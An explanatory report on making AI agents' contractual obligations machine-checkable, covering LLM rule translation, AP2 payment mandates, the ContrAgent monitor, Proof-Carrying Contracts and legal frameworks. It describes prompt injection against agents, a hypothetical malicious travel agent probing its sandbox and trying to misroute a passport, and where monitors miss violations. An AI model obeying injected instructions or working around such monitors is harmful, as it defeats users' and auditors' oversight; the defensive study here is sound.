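If people find formulas hard to write, AI models could translate the prose for them. Wiles asked GPT-4 to turn four English statements into input/output logic, the system that treats norms as pairs of conditions and duties. Three of the four translations ran without errors but encoded the wrong norm:

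| Statement | What the code did |
|---|---|
| People who are blond or not wearing a tie ought to leave the room | Ordered everyone to leave |
| If a manager must do something, his secretary must write it in his diary | Imposed the duty on the secretary even when the other person was not a manager |
| A satellite must stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station | Measured the distance along the ground and ignored altitude |

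GPT-4 had written tests for the first two, but it didn't catch the failures, and Wiles found them only when he was preparing the paper. In the first, three of the four tests involved someone who should leave, so code that ordered everyone out seemed to work. In the second, GPT-4 wrote in a comment that the secretary should have no duty, directly above an output that gave her one.

The sample is tiny and the model is old. Wiles used the January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 in one long session, didn't repeat any trials and judged the results himself. The experiment shows that a careful author can miss such errors, but it provides almost no evidence of how often they occur.

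Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, tested translation on a larger scale, using 443 rules from the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand. Their system uses Mistral 7B, a small open model, to label each rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition and write it as a logical formula. A fixed program then turns the formula into a SHACL data check. For one rule, the steps look roughly like this:

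```
Prose:    Students must register before classes begin.
Formula:  for every x: Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes))
Check:    every Student has at least one "registerBefore" entry
```

The model labelled 86.9% of the rules correctly and produced a well-formed formula for 79.2%. Many of the failures involved long or compound sentences. On 69 finished checks, the system had an F1 score of 0.866 out of a maximum of 1, where both false alarms and missed cases lower the score. The project also produced the reference answers for that test, so the test was not independent.

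The example above shows that a correct label and a valid check may not be enough. The check looks for an entry called "registerBefore" but doesn't compare any dates. Whoever creates the entry has to decide whether the student registered in time, so the software no longer tests the deadline.

The system's most common labelling mistake was to turn permissions into obligations, as it did with 22 of the 75 permissions. In the hospital's terms, "may analyse" would become "must analyse", and a firm that decided not to analyse the records would be in breach. The system's average F1 for labelling fell from 0.810 to 0.370 on clauses from leases, where its F1 for permissions was only 0.038. Leases often state a permission as "the tenant shall be entitled to", and the model treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation.

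In *Lost in EU Regulation?*, Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues at the University of Bologna (2025) instead used the larger open model Llama 3.3 70B to extract the parts of each duty from the EU's GDPR, Digital Services Act and AI Act. The model first had to distinguish real duties from other sentences containing words such as "shall", and then identify who must do what, for whom and under which conditions. Legal experts checked 30 sentences from each law. Galli, Dal Pont and colleagues (2026) report a separate evaluation on the AI Act alone in *Approaching the AI Act... with AI*.

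| Work | Text | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaewsawee and colleagues | University rules | Label the type of rule | 86.9% correct |
| Kaewsawee and colleagues | University rules | Produce a well-formed formula | 79.2% of rules |
| Dal Pont and colleagues | Three EU laws | Distinguish duties from other sentences | 84% correct |
| Dal Pont and colleagues | Three EU laws | Identify who has the duty | 90% correct |
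| Dal Pont and colleagues | GDPR | Identify the conditions | 45% correct |
| Galli and colleagues | AI Act | Distinguish duties from other sentences | 93% precision |
| Galli and colleagues | AI Act | Identify who has the duty | Over 99% correct |

The results come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. They also depend on who marks the answers. Both Bologna papers report 603 obligations among 729 candidate sentences in the AI Act, which suggests that they assess the same output. Yet the experts in the earlier paper rated 86% of the classifications as correct. Part of the gap between the two papers' scores may arise because the earlier paper counted any disagreement between two experts as an error, and because accuracy and precision are different measures. The 45% for GDPR conditions is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 62%.

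The hospital's terms rely most on the difficult parts. The duty to notify applies only if the firm has missed the deadline. Neither Bologna paper treats time limits as a separate part of a duty, and Dal Pont and colleagues leave out duties that arise from a breach. A system that was over 99% accurate on who must do what could still fail to capture day 30 or the 24-hour limit.

None of these teams used one of the leading models of 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes. But even small error rates add up over a whole contract. A translator that gets each duty right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will get all 20 duties in a contract right only 12% of the time. At 99% accuracy per duty, that rises to 82%. The parties would still need a way to find the remaining errors.

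The hospital and the firm should also translate the prose only once. Kaewsawee and colleagues got identical output when they repeated a run on the same machine, but a different graphics card produced 360 well-formed formulas instead of 351 with the same model and settings. If the hospital and the firm each translated the paragraph, they might end up with different obligations. It would be safer for one to translate it and both to check and sign the result.

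### Reading the translation back

One way to check a formal rule is to translate it back into prose and compare the result with the original. This lets the hospital's lawyer look for errors without reading code. Suppose a model translates the deletion duty as follows:

```
Original:  The firm must delete the records before day 30.

Formal:    fulfilled if any record in the 1,200
           has a deletion entry before day 30
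```

The word `any` should be `all`. The rule runs without errors and gives the right verdict in the two most obvious tests:

| Records deleted before day 30 | Correct rule (`all`) | Faulty rule (`any`) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Violated | Violated |
| All 1,200 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| 700 | Violated | Fulfilled |

Only the third test reveals the mistake. If nobody thinks of that test, the firm could delete one record and keep the other 1,199 without having to notify the hospital.

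A literal translation back into prose would be "The firm must delete at least one of the records before day 30." The lawyer would probably notice the error at once. But a language model might write "The firm must delete records before day 30", which sounds natural but hides the error again. This is more likely if the model has seen the original, because it may repeat what the drafter meant instead of what the code does. A program that fills in fixed sentence templates is safer. Its English will be clumsy, but it will always express `any` and `all` differently.

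Translating a formal rule back into English can't reveal every problem. If the rule uses "delete" to mean removal from the working database, the English version will still say "delete" unless the template also prints the definition. A clause missing from the formal rule produces no English sentence, so the lawyer has to check that every part of the original appears in the new version. People also become less careful after reading many sentences that match the original.

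Tests find different errors, so the parties should use both methods. Wiles recommends that models propose translations and people verify them with tests, but warns that the tests need checking too. The parties could also have two models translate the terms independently, then use a program to search for an event log on which the two versions give different verdicts. In this example, the program would find the case of the 700 records unless both models had made the same mistake.

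### Formal terms with a named judge

The parties to a contract can write dates, sums and recorded acts in a formal language, leave the rest in prose and name someone to interpret the prose. Wiles similarly concludes that people should formalise the parts of law in general that suit it. He observes that illegal results from tax software come mostly from how people classified the facts, not from the calculation.

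For the hospital's terms, the division might look like this:

| Subject | Formal part | Question for the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | All 1,200 records, before midnight at the start of day 30 by the hospital's clock | Does a backup that the firm cannot open still count as a copy? |
| Transfers | A log entry with a destination country for each transfer | Has the firm "sent" a record if an employee views it from Brazil? |
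| Notice | A message within 24 hours of the missed deadline | Did the message contain enough detail to count as notice? |

An evaluator can handle most cases without the judge. If the firm has deleted nothing by day 30, the verdict is "violated" under any definition of deletion. If it has deleted the records from its database but still has locked backups, the evaluator returns "referred" and asks the judge only whether that counts as deletion. The contract should specify what happens until the judge answers, for example that the firm must keep the backups locked. Otherwise either side could gain by delaying the answer.

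The judge's decision can then become part of the definition. Once the judge has ruled that locked backups count as copies, evaluators can apply that ruling to later contracts that adopt it. Courts similarly use precedent to keep their decisions consistent. He et al. argue that methods for training AI models on written principles largely lack such safeguards.

The judge could be an AI model or a person, such as the expert that Proof-Carrying Contracts provides for. A model would be cheaper and faster. The contract could specify the exact version and whether it should read terms narrowly or broadly, which should reduce disagreement over how to apply them. But if thousands of contracts named the same model, one mistake would affect all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues have a similar worry about relying on a single judge. The developer might also withdraw the model before a dispute arose. A right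 of appeal to a person would help with both problems.

Some indirect evidence supports combining structure with prose. In the workplace test by Wei and colleagues, one model did much better when given both a written explanation and a structured record of its promises than when given the explanation alone, though the gains for the other models could be due to chance.

The prose and formal parts of a mixed contract can conflict. If the deadline is "promptly" in the prose and 30 days in the formal part, the parties need to know which prevails. The same question arises for AULA, the legal architecture of Blycha and colleagues, which also pairs prose with code. The simplest solution is to state each thing only once, with the deadline in the formal part and the meaning of "delete" in the prose. Every formal term should refer to its prose definition, so that nobody mistakes an entry marked `deleted`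 for proof that the firm has destroyed every copy.

Formal terms will not always be worth the extra work. Two agents arranging a single cheap purchase can probably rely on a clear paragraph and the ordinary courts. The hospital has more reason to use formal terms, because a year later an auditor may have to check 1,200 deletions, and the firm may have similar agreements with dozens of other hospitals.

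## How could others check that an AI system has honoured an obligation?

Suppose an auditor comes a year later to check whether the firm deleted the hospital's 1,200 patient records before day 30. The firm hands over the terms and its event log, and an evaluator returns "fulfilled". That verdict is only as good as the two files, so the auditor has three questions to answer:

| Question | What could have gone wrong |
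|---|---|
| Did both parties agree to this text? | The hospital's copy says day 30 and the firm's says day 60 |
| Did the agent act within the text? | The agent deleted 700 records and kept 500 |
| Is the record true? | The log lists deletions that never happened |

Signatures help others check what was agreed, while monitors and machine-checked proofs help them check how the system behaved. None of these does much to establish that the record of that behaviour is true, which is the hardest part of checking that something was deleted.

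### Signed mandates for payments

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys. AP2 is built around mandates, signed files that state what a user has authorised an agent to do. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, and the agent shows it to the companies that handle the payment.

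AP2's specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, distinguishes open mandates, which set limits before the agent has found anything to buy, from closed mandates, which authorise one particular purchase. A user who is present can approve closed mandates directly. If the user will be away, they approve open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key.

The sample files in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* are for a pair of gold sneakers:

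| | Open mandates | Closed mandates |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One pair of limited-edition gold sneakers | The same pair |
| Seller | Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant |
| Price | At most $200 | $199 |
| Signed by | The company that provides the agent | The agent |
| Valid for | One hour | This purchase |

The purchase takes four steps:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, and a "trusted surface" shows them to the user for approval. This is a screen that ordinary code controls, because AP2 doesn't allow an AI model to do so.
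2. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs a file listing the item and the price.
3. The agent signs the closed mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's file, so a thief can't use the payment mandate for a different purchase. AP2's *Payment Mandate* uses this hash as the transaction's identifier.
4. The merchant checks the item and the seller against the open checkout mandate, and the user's wallet provider checks the price and the payee against the open payment mandate. If everything matches, the payment goes through, and the merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

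Each type of limit has a published procedure for checking it, so two merchants should reach the same result. In an example from AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, a user wants one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with red shoes and socks passes. A basket with both pairs of shoes fails, and so does one with only red shoes.

Under AP2, software must treat a type of limit it doesn't recognise as failed, whereas under P3P and the AI Preferences vocabulary it ignores what it doesn't recognise. If the hospital's terms contained an unfamiliar clause about backups, AP2's rule would stop the deal rather than let the firm's agent ignore the clause. AP2 also puts a version number in the name of every mandate type, such as `mandate.payment.1`, and software must match the name exactly. An incompatible revision gets a new number, so the meaning doesn't change under the same name.

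### What does a signature prove?

Suppose the user later complains that she never ordered the sneakers. Whoever handles the dispute collects both mandates and both receipts, recomputes the hashes and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If everything matches, under AP2 the files can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". A card network can then compare the mandate with the complaint. The specification leaves open how long anyone must keep the files and how the network should decide the case.

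This evidence has several gaps. In the sample, the agent's provider signs the open mandates, not the user. AP2 permits this when the merchant trusts the provider to obtain the user's consent, but the signature then proves only that the provider claimed to have that consent. AP2 also has a stronger option, in which the user signs with a digital credential from a separate issuer, such as a payment card credential.

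A valid mandate also doesn't show that the agent chose well. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A hijacked agent might buy the worst item that the mandate allows, but it can't spend more than $200.

The limit on repeat purchases is weaker. An agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. But payment companies "may" reject overlapping mandates and are not required to, so enforcement depends partly on software on the agent's own side.

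A checkout receipt marked "Success" means that the merchant accepted the order. It doesn't show that the sneakers arrived.

AP2 lets others define new types of mandate, and its designers expect that the model could apply beyond payments. The hospital and the firm could use the same technique to sign their terms, and the auditor could then rule out a forged deadline, as with a Ricardian contract. But if the firm later signed a statement such as "we deleted all 1,200 records on day 20", the signature would prove only that the firm made the statement. That might matter in court, but the statement could still be false.

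Payment records are easier to check because several parties with different interests sign them. To fake a purchase, a shopping agent would also need receipts from the merchant and the payment processor. By contrast, a firm can delete records, or claim to have done so, without involving anyone else.

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes a second contribution to the alliance, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which provides evidence of what a user authorised. Mastercard developed it with Google so that banks and merchants can check an authorisation without relying on one company's private logs. Each party sees only the part it needs. A hospital could use the same idea to show a subcontractor the deletion clause without revealing the fee. Kaushik warns that without coordination, protocols will represent consent in different ways. He has an interest in saying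 so, because his organisation would do the coordinating, but the history of ODRL suggests that he is right to worry.

### Turning a rule into a monitor

A monitor is a program that follows an agent's actions as they occur and reports or blocks breaches. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents a monitor called ContrAgent. It can check each tool call before it runs, as AgenticRei does, or replay a finished log for an auditor.

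ContrAgent reduces every action to a set of yes-or-no tests. In one example, a shop's agent may not issue a refund before someone approves it, and the refund may not exceed $42. Suppose someone has approved a refund and the agent tries to issue one for $50. The test "is this a refund?" returns yes and the test "is the amount at most 42?" returns no, so ContrAgent blocks the call and sends the agent an explanation.

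Rules about the order of events use linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic. The deletion duty without its deadline would be:

```
G(receive → F delete)
```

This means that whenever the firm receives the records, it must eventually delete them. ContrAgent turns such a formula into a finite-state checker, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and can change state as events arrive. The checker for this formula needs only two states, "nothing owed" and "deletion owed".

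The checker doesn't do what the hospital wants. On day 31 the firm might still have the records, but the state would be "deletion owed" and not "violated", because the firm could still delete them later. To include the deadline, the drafter has to add an event for the start of day 30:

```
G(receive → (¬day30 U delete))
```

Now day 30 must not begin until the firm has deleted the records. The checker needs a third state:

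| Current state | The firm receives the records | The firm deletes the last record | Day 30 begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | Deletion owed | Nothing owed | Nothing owed |
| Deletion owed | Deletion owed | Nothing owed | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

An auditor can run this checker by hand. If the firm receives the records, analyses them and deletes them on day 20, the state goes from "nothing owed" to "deletion owed" and back. If it deletes them on day 35, the state is already "violated" and the deletion doesn't change it. The duty to notify would need a separate checker.

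ContrAgent would need changes to run this version. Its formal model counts the agent's actions, not days. The software can measure the time since an earlier event, but Xiao and colleagues describe this as an addition outside the formal model. If the firm's agent does nothing on day 30, the monitor has no new action to check, so another program would have to supply an event marking that day.

A second difficulty is that ContrAgent marks every pending duty as failed when an agent's session ends. If the firm's agent returned its analysis on day 2 and ended the session, ContrAgent would mark the deletion duty as failed 28 days early. The firm would have to keep the session open or carry the checker's state over to the next one. Both problems look solvable, but the hospital and the firm would have to solve them the same way to get the same verdict.

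A ContrAgent contract also separates what the agent guarantees from what it assumes about its surroundings. For instance, the hospital's terms could include the assumption that no court orders the firm to keep the records. If a court did so on day 20 and the firm complied, replaying the log would show a failed assumption rather than a breach by the firm.

### How well do monitors work?

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Some tasks ask for something that the written procedure permits, and others ask for something that it forbids. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the averages were:

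| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | None |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| A second AI model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The prompt and the second model prevented most violations, but they also blocked many legitimate tasks. With a smaller Gemini model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. One would expect this if the check doesn't depend on the agent's own judgement.

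When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the procedures, their rules detected about 75% of them. They attribute almost all the misses to gaps in the rules, not to errors in reading the log. This doesn't conflict with the 98%, which comes from blocking actions during live tasks. An auditor should give more weight to the 75%, because an auditor also works from a finished record.

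Another test used recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 models. ContrAgent would have cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, but it used the benchmark's information about which recipients were legitimate for each task, and a company might not have that information. Most of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call. Some only required the agent to write something in its reply. Similarly, the firm's agent could reveal a patient's diagnosis in an ordinary message without calling a tool to send a file.

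Xiao and colleagues also show why completing a task is weak evidence of compliance. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks four times in a row, depending on the field, but it always broke at least one procedural rule in doing so. Most of these failures came from one minor rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed four times with no violation rose to between 19% and 59%.

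ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of its three authors work. Independent tests would be useful, especially with rules from real contracts. SOPBench's procedures are already structured, which removes much of the difficulty of translating prose.

### A monitor's rules depend on its tools

Xiao and colleagues call their library of rules portable because it works unchanged with any AI model that uses the same tools. They have good evidence for this from replaying the SOPBench rules on runs by 23 models. For 19 of the models, fewer than 1% of safe runs caused a false alarm. A hospital could therefore switch its agent to a new model and keep its rules.

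But the hospital and the firm have different software. The hospital might write its rules for tools called `delete_record` and `send_file`, while the firm's are called `purge` and `upload`.

| What the firm does | Correct verdict | Verdict from the hospital's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes every record with `purge` on day 20 | Fulfilled | Violated on day 30 |
| Sends the records to Brazil with `upload` | Violated | No violation |

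Someone would have to write a table linking each of the firm's tools to the hospital's terms, which is another form of the same vocabulary problem. ContrAgent is portable between models, but an obligation language must also be portable between institutions.

ContrAgent does share one important property with a portable language, which is that the same log always produces the same verdict. Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026), as Xiao and colleagues describe it, instead enforces contracts in a probabilistic sense. That may suit agents whose behaviour varies from run to run, but a hospital that wants to know whether its patients' records still exist needs a definite answer. FORGE, another system from 2026, gives definite answers but can't require a later action, so it could make the firm obtain approval before analysing the records but couldn't represent the duty to delete them afterwards.

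An auditor cannot use any of this to establish whether the log is true. ContrAgent relies on the surrounding software to report events accurately, and Xiao and colleagues leave protecting that channel to others. If `delete_record` reports success but removes nothing, the checker still moves to "nothing owed".

### Proof before action

Proof-Carrying Contracts, the system by Ciliberto and colleagues that runs a tool call only if the agent proves that it respects the agreement, gives a stronger guarantee about conduct. In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. Three constraints must hold at every moment:

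- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency also earns €300, which sits in escrow until the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and the visa has come through. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

The agency's agent works inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the escrow money. For each tool call, the Airlock generates a mathematical statement that must be true for the call to be safe. The agent must supply a proof of the statement, and a small program checks it. If the agent has already committed €900, it can book a €500 room by proving that 900 + 500 ≤ 2,000, which it can do easily. It can't book a €1,200 room, because 900 + 1,200 ≤ 2,000 is false and so has no proof.

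Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has bad intentions. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, and the Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one, gets a 5, and asks again, but gets the same recorded 5 because the evidence hasn't changed. It then books a hotel rated 8. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a new address. The Airlock refuses because the address isn't the consulate's, so it doesn't have to recognise the attack.

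The family doesn't have to set a limit for each payment or foresee every trick, as it would with an ordinary list of permitted actions. The agent can spend the €2,000 in any order it likes, as long as it can justify each step. But the Airlock also blocks a safe action if the agent can't find a proof for it.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold throughout the task for any agent, even a malicious one, under assumptions that don't concern the agent. The word "recorded" is important in those constraints, because the proofs are about the Airlock's records:

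| Constraint | What the proofs establish | What the family still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Recorded commitments never exceed €2,000 | No hotel charges more than the amount booked |
| Passport | The only recorded recipient is the consulate | Every tool that can send the passport records the recipient |
| Hotels | Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 | The rating reflects the hotel |

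The rating comes from an appointed expert, which in this example is an AI model with a fixed prompt that examines photos and reviews. Both parties choose the expert when they sign and agree to treat its rating as true, so the agency can't dispute the rating afterwards. But if the photos are misleading, the model may approve a bad hotel for the family's three-night stay, and the proof that the hotel is good enough will still be valid.

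The parties also have to trust the Airlock. Its software is open, and both can verify which version is running before they sign, so it doesn't matter much who operates the machine. This is a better basis for trust than an agent's promise, because once experts have examined a small proof checker, many contracts can rely on it.

So far, the system covers one agent under one contract, but the analysis firm may hold records from dozens of hospitals, and an act that one contract requires could break another. Ciliberto and colleagues have published their code and machine-checked proofs, but the travel contract is an illustration that did not involve real hotels or consulates. The hospital would also need accurate models of what the firm's tools do, including its database and backup system.

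### When nobody can see the act

Some of the hospital's terms are much easier to check than others, whichever mechanism the parties use.

| Duty | Who besides the firm would notice? | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the hospital | The hospital | A receipt that the hospital signs |
| Pay the €5,000 fee | Both banks | A payment record |
| Keep the records in the EU | The recipient, if it speaks up | A log of all outgoing transfers |
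| Delete every copy | Nobody | The firm's own log, an inspection |

An inspector who finds one copy of the records has proved that the firm failed to delete them, but no finite amount of evidence can prove that every copy is gone. The inspector can search the database, the backups and the employees' laptops and still miss a copy on a memory stick in a drawer.

Better logs help a little. The firm could include in each log entry a hash of the entry before it, and send the latest hash to the hospital every night. If it then rewrote the entry for day 12 on day 40, the hospital could detect the change because the hashes would no longer match. But the firm could still leave a transfer out of the log on day 12 or record a deletion that never took place.

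The hospital could also rely less on the firm's honesty by encrypting the records and controlling the key. If it destroys the key on day 29, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including the ones in the firm's backups. This fails if the firm saved a decrypted copy during the analysis.

A more thorough solution would follow the travel contract, in which the Airlock holds the passport and never passes its contents to the agent. If an Airlock held the patient records, the firm's agent could ask for calculations and receive only the results. The Airlock would erase the records at the deadline, and the firm would have no copies to delete. A ban on taking data out, which the Airlock can enforce by checking each request, would replace a duty to delete that nobody can observe.

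The results could still reveal information about individual patients. An agent that asks for the total age of all 1,200 patients, and then for the total age of 1,199 of them, learns the age of the remaining patient. The contract would therefore need rules about which questions the agent may ask. This arrangement also wouldn't work for analyses that require a person or a model to read the full records.

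Where the firm must hold the data, the obligation should specify what evidence the parties will accept. For example, the firm might have to provide a deletion entry for each of the 1,200 records and a signed statement about its backups, and allow one inspection, all of which an evaluator can check. But the firm's duty should still be to delete the records, not merely to produce the evidence. Otherwise, a firm that produced the evidence but overlooked a copy would have complied. After a successful inspection, a suitable verdict would be "no violation found", which the auditor could change if a copy turned up later.

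## Who would give such a language legal force and keep it compatible?

Suppose an inspector finds a copy of the hospital's records on the firm's servers on day 60, and every evaluator returns "violated". The hospital wants compensation, but the agent that accepted the terms owns nothing and nobody can sue it, so the hospital needs a court to treat the machine-readable text as a contract with the firm. Existing contract law can probably do most of this. Keeping the language compatible between organisations and countries is a separate job that no institution yet does for the obligations of AI agents in general.

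### Whose obligation is it?

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws, which have no force until a country enacts them. It adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. In the guide published with the text, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems, including AI systems, as tools with no will or legal personality. The hospital's terms therefore bind whoever the receiving agent acts for.

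Article 7 of the Model Law gives two rules for finding that person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing the system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to whoever used the system for that purpose, and a court may consider who deployed it, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the firm rented its agent from a software company that ran it on its own servers, the duty to delete would probably still fall on the firm, because it used the agent to obtain the records. Any claim the firm had against the software company would depend on other law.

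The firm can't avoid responsibility just by showing that the agent did something unexpected. Article 8, which countries may leave out, makes a narrow exception: the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the firm's agent agreed to pay €5 million instead of €5,000, the hospital should have suspected a mistake, so it couldn't demand the money. If the agent agreed to delete the records before day 20, the firm might be just as surprised, but the hospital would have no reason to suspect a mistake and could hold the firm to the date.

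This test is harder to apply when both sides use agents, because perhaps nobody at the hospital saw the offer. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine what a party knew or intended in such a case. One suggestion was to look at how the party had programmed its system and the circumstances in which it used the system. UNCITRAL left the rule out, so judges will have to decide case by case.

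Under Article 6 of the Model Law, a court also may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because its terms are in computer code. Each country's own law still determines how courts read the code. The Model Law is the newest of six texts on electronic commerce whose provisions UNCITRAL (2026) has been compiling. More than 90 countries had enacted the oldest of the six, from 1996, by the time UNCITRAL adopted the newest, so getting countries to enact a model law can work, though slowly.

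### A 30-day duty coded as 31 days

The Law Commission, which advises the government on the law of England and Wales, has looked at interpretation more closely. According to its project page, *Smart contracts*, it concluded in November 2021 that existing law can support "smart legal contracts" without new legislation. These are binding contracts in which a program defines or performs some of the obligations. They may consist of prose with code that only carries it out, of prose and code that both contain terms, or of code alone. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the first form is the most widely used and tends to raise no new legal issues, while few businesses are likely to write a complex commercial contract entirely in code.

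To interpret a coded term, the Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021) recommends asking what it would mean to a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who understands code. Suppose the hospital's contract contains the deletion duty twice, and a programmer has made a mistake:

```
Prose:  The Firm must delete the Records before day 30.
Code:   deletion_deadline = day 31
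```

The firm deletes the last record at noon on day 30. By the prose it is half a day late, and by the code it is on time. The verdict depends on what the parties agreed about the two texts:

| Contract | Text that governs | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| States that prose prevails | Prose | Violated |
| States that code prevails | Code | Fulfilled, unless a court corrects the code |
| Has no such clause, and the code only carries out the prose | Prose | Violated |
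| Has no such clause, and both texts contain terms | The court has to reconcile them | Uncertain |
| Is entirely in code | Code | Fulfilled, unless a court corrects the code |

A court in England and Wales can correct a written contract that fails to record what both parties intended, a remedy called rectification. The hospital has a good case if their emails show that both had agreed on 30 days, but if the hospital meant 30 days and the firm honestly meant 31, there is usually no shared intention to restore. Rectification is also less useful if the code runs on a blockchain that nobody can alter, because the court might then have to order the parties to correct the outcome between themselves.

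A reasonable coder's reading can differ from what the computer does. Suppose the programmer correctly wrote `day 30`, but a fault in the date-handling software made the evaluator wait until day 31. The evaluator would return "fulfilled" for a deletion at noon on day 30. A reasonable coder would still read the deadline as day 30, so the firm would be late even if the contract gave priority to the code. An evaluator's result is therefore evidence of what a coded term means, but a court doesn't have to accept it. A published formal semantics would help because the court could check the evaluator's behaviour against it.

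Giving either the prose or the code priority has a drawback. A Ricardian contract keeps the agreement in prose, which suits the hospital's lawyers, but if the prose prevails, a firm can be in breach even though its agent faithfully followed the agreed code. If the code prevails, the agents can plan with confidence, but a typing mistake can become part of the agreement.

The Law Commission encourages parties to deal with both problems in the contract itself, according to SCL's *Law Commission concludes that the laws of England and Wales can accommodate smart legal contracts*. They can state how the prose and code relate and who bears the risk if the code performs badly. A fair clause for the hospital might give priority to the prose but excuse a party that followed the code in good faith until someone pointed out the error. The firm would then have to delete the records as soon as it learned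 of the mistake, but would owe nothing for the half day. Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, suggests also including a prose explanation of the code, or the list of terms the parties prepared before hiring a programmer. Either would help show that both sides meant 30 days.

### AULA

The Model Law helps a court determine, after a dispute has begun, who is responsible for an agent's action. Blycha and colleagues want that information in a register before the agent acts. Their design from November 2026, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would handle the hospital's records roughly as follows:

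1. The firm registers its agent, and the entry ties the agent to the firm. The hospital can register the records in the same way.
2. The two organisations sign a "smart legal instrument", which contains their terms in prose and in clauses that software can run.
3. A plug-in called a legal interlock checks each of the agent's actions against those clauses before the agent performs it. It can allow the action, refuse it or refer it to a responsible person. If it lacks some information, it passes the question to a central service.
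4. The interlocks on both sides report which version of the terms they applied and which verdict they reached, and another system compares the reports.

If the firm's agent tried to send a record to Brazil on day 12, the firm's interlock would block it. If that interlock had an old version of the terms without the ban, the comparison would expose the difference. The comparison wouldn't expose the 31-day mistake, because both interlocks would run the same faulty clause and produce the same result.

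AULA also allows a clause that brings in the relevant law as it stands at the time of each act. The verdict record then identifies the version of every legal provision that the interlock applied, so an auditor could work out why the same act was lawful in March and unlawful in June.

Blycha and colleagues list several limits. Badly drafted instruments can do more harm than they prevent, and lawyers have little experience of writing contracts that run while an agent works. For most actions, the system discovers a mismatch only afterwards, when the records may already be in Brazil, though the parties can require both interlocks to approve certain kinds of action in advance. If the parties encrypt their exchanges end to end, the system can compare less. An agent can also create a helper agent through software that AULA doesn't support, and the helper lacks the credential that limits its authority.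 When the interlock refers a decision to a person, AULA records the approval but can't make the person read the request carefully.

Harm to outsiders raises a harder legal problem. If the firm leaks a diagnosis, the patient has to rely on the general law, such as negligence, because they are not a party to the hospital's contract. The contract may divide the risk between the hospital and the firm, but it is unclear how that division affects the patient's claim. Blycha and colleagues consider this the most significant legal question that AULA leaves open.

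There are no results yet for AULA. Simulations to compare the harm that agents cause with and without it are running on a supercomputer. The full specification of AURA, the protocol through which one organisation's software would verify an agent registered by another, has not yet been written. Until it is published, nobody can tell how well independent versions of AULA would work together.

### Should registration be compulsory?

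Every other part of AULA depends on registration. Blycha and colleagues envisage registers that governments run or accredit, and an economy in which an agent can't transact without a registered legal person behind it.

A register would help most when companies deal with AI agents they don't know. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they can't tell what the customer has authorised. A register matters less when everyone knows whose software is involved, because the law can already hold that company responsible. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The hospital and the firm also know each other and can name themselves in the contract.

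Dishonest operators may not register at all. Registered organisations can refuse to deal with them, and any organisation can adopt that policy without a new law. But this would put pressure on unregistered operators only once registration was common, since a company that refused unregistered agents today would have almost nobody left to deal with. Blycha and colleagues accept that a participant with enough means and motive could still operate outside the system.

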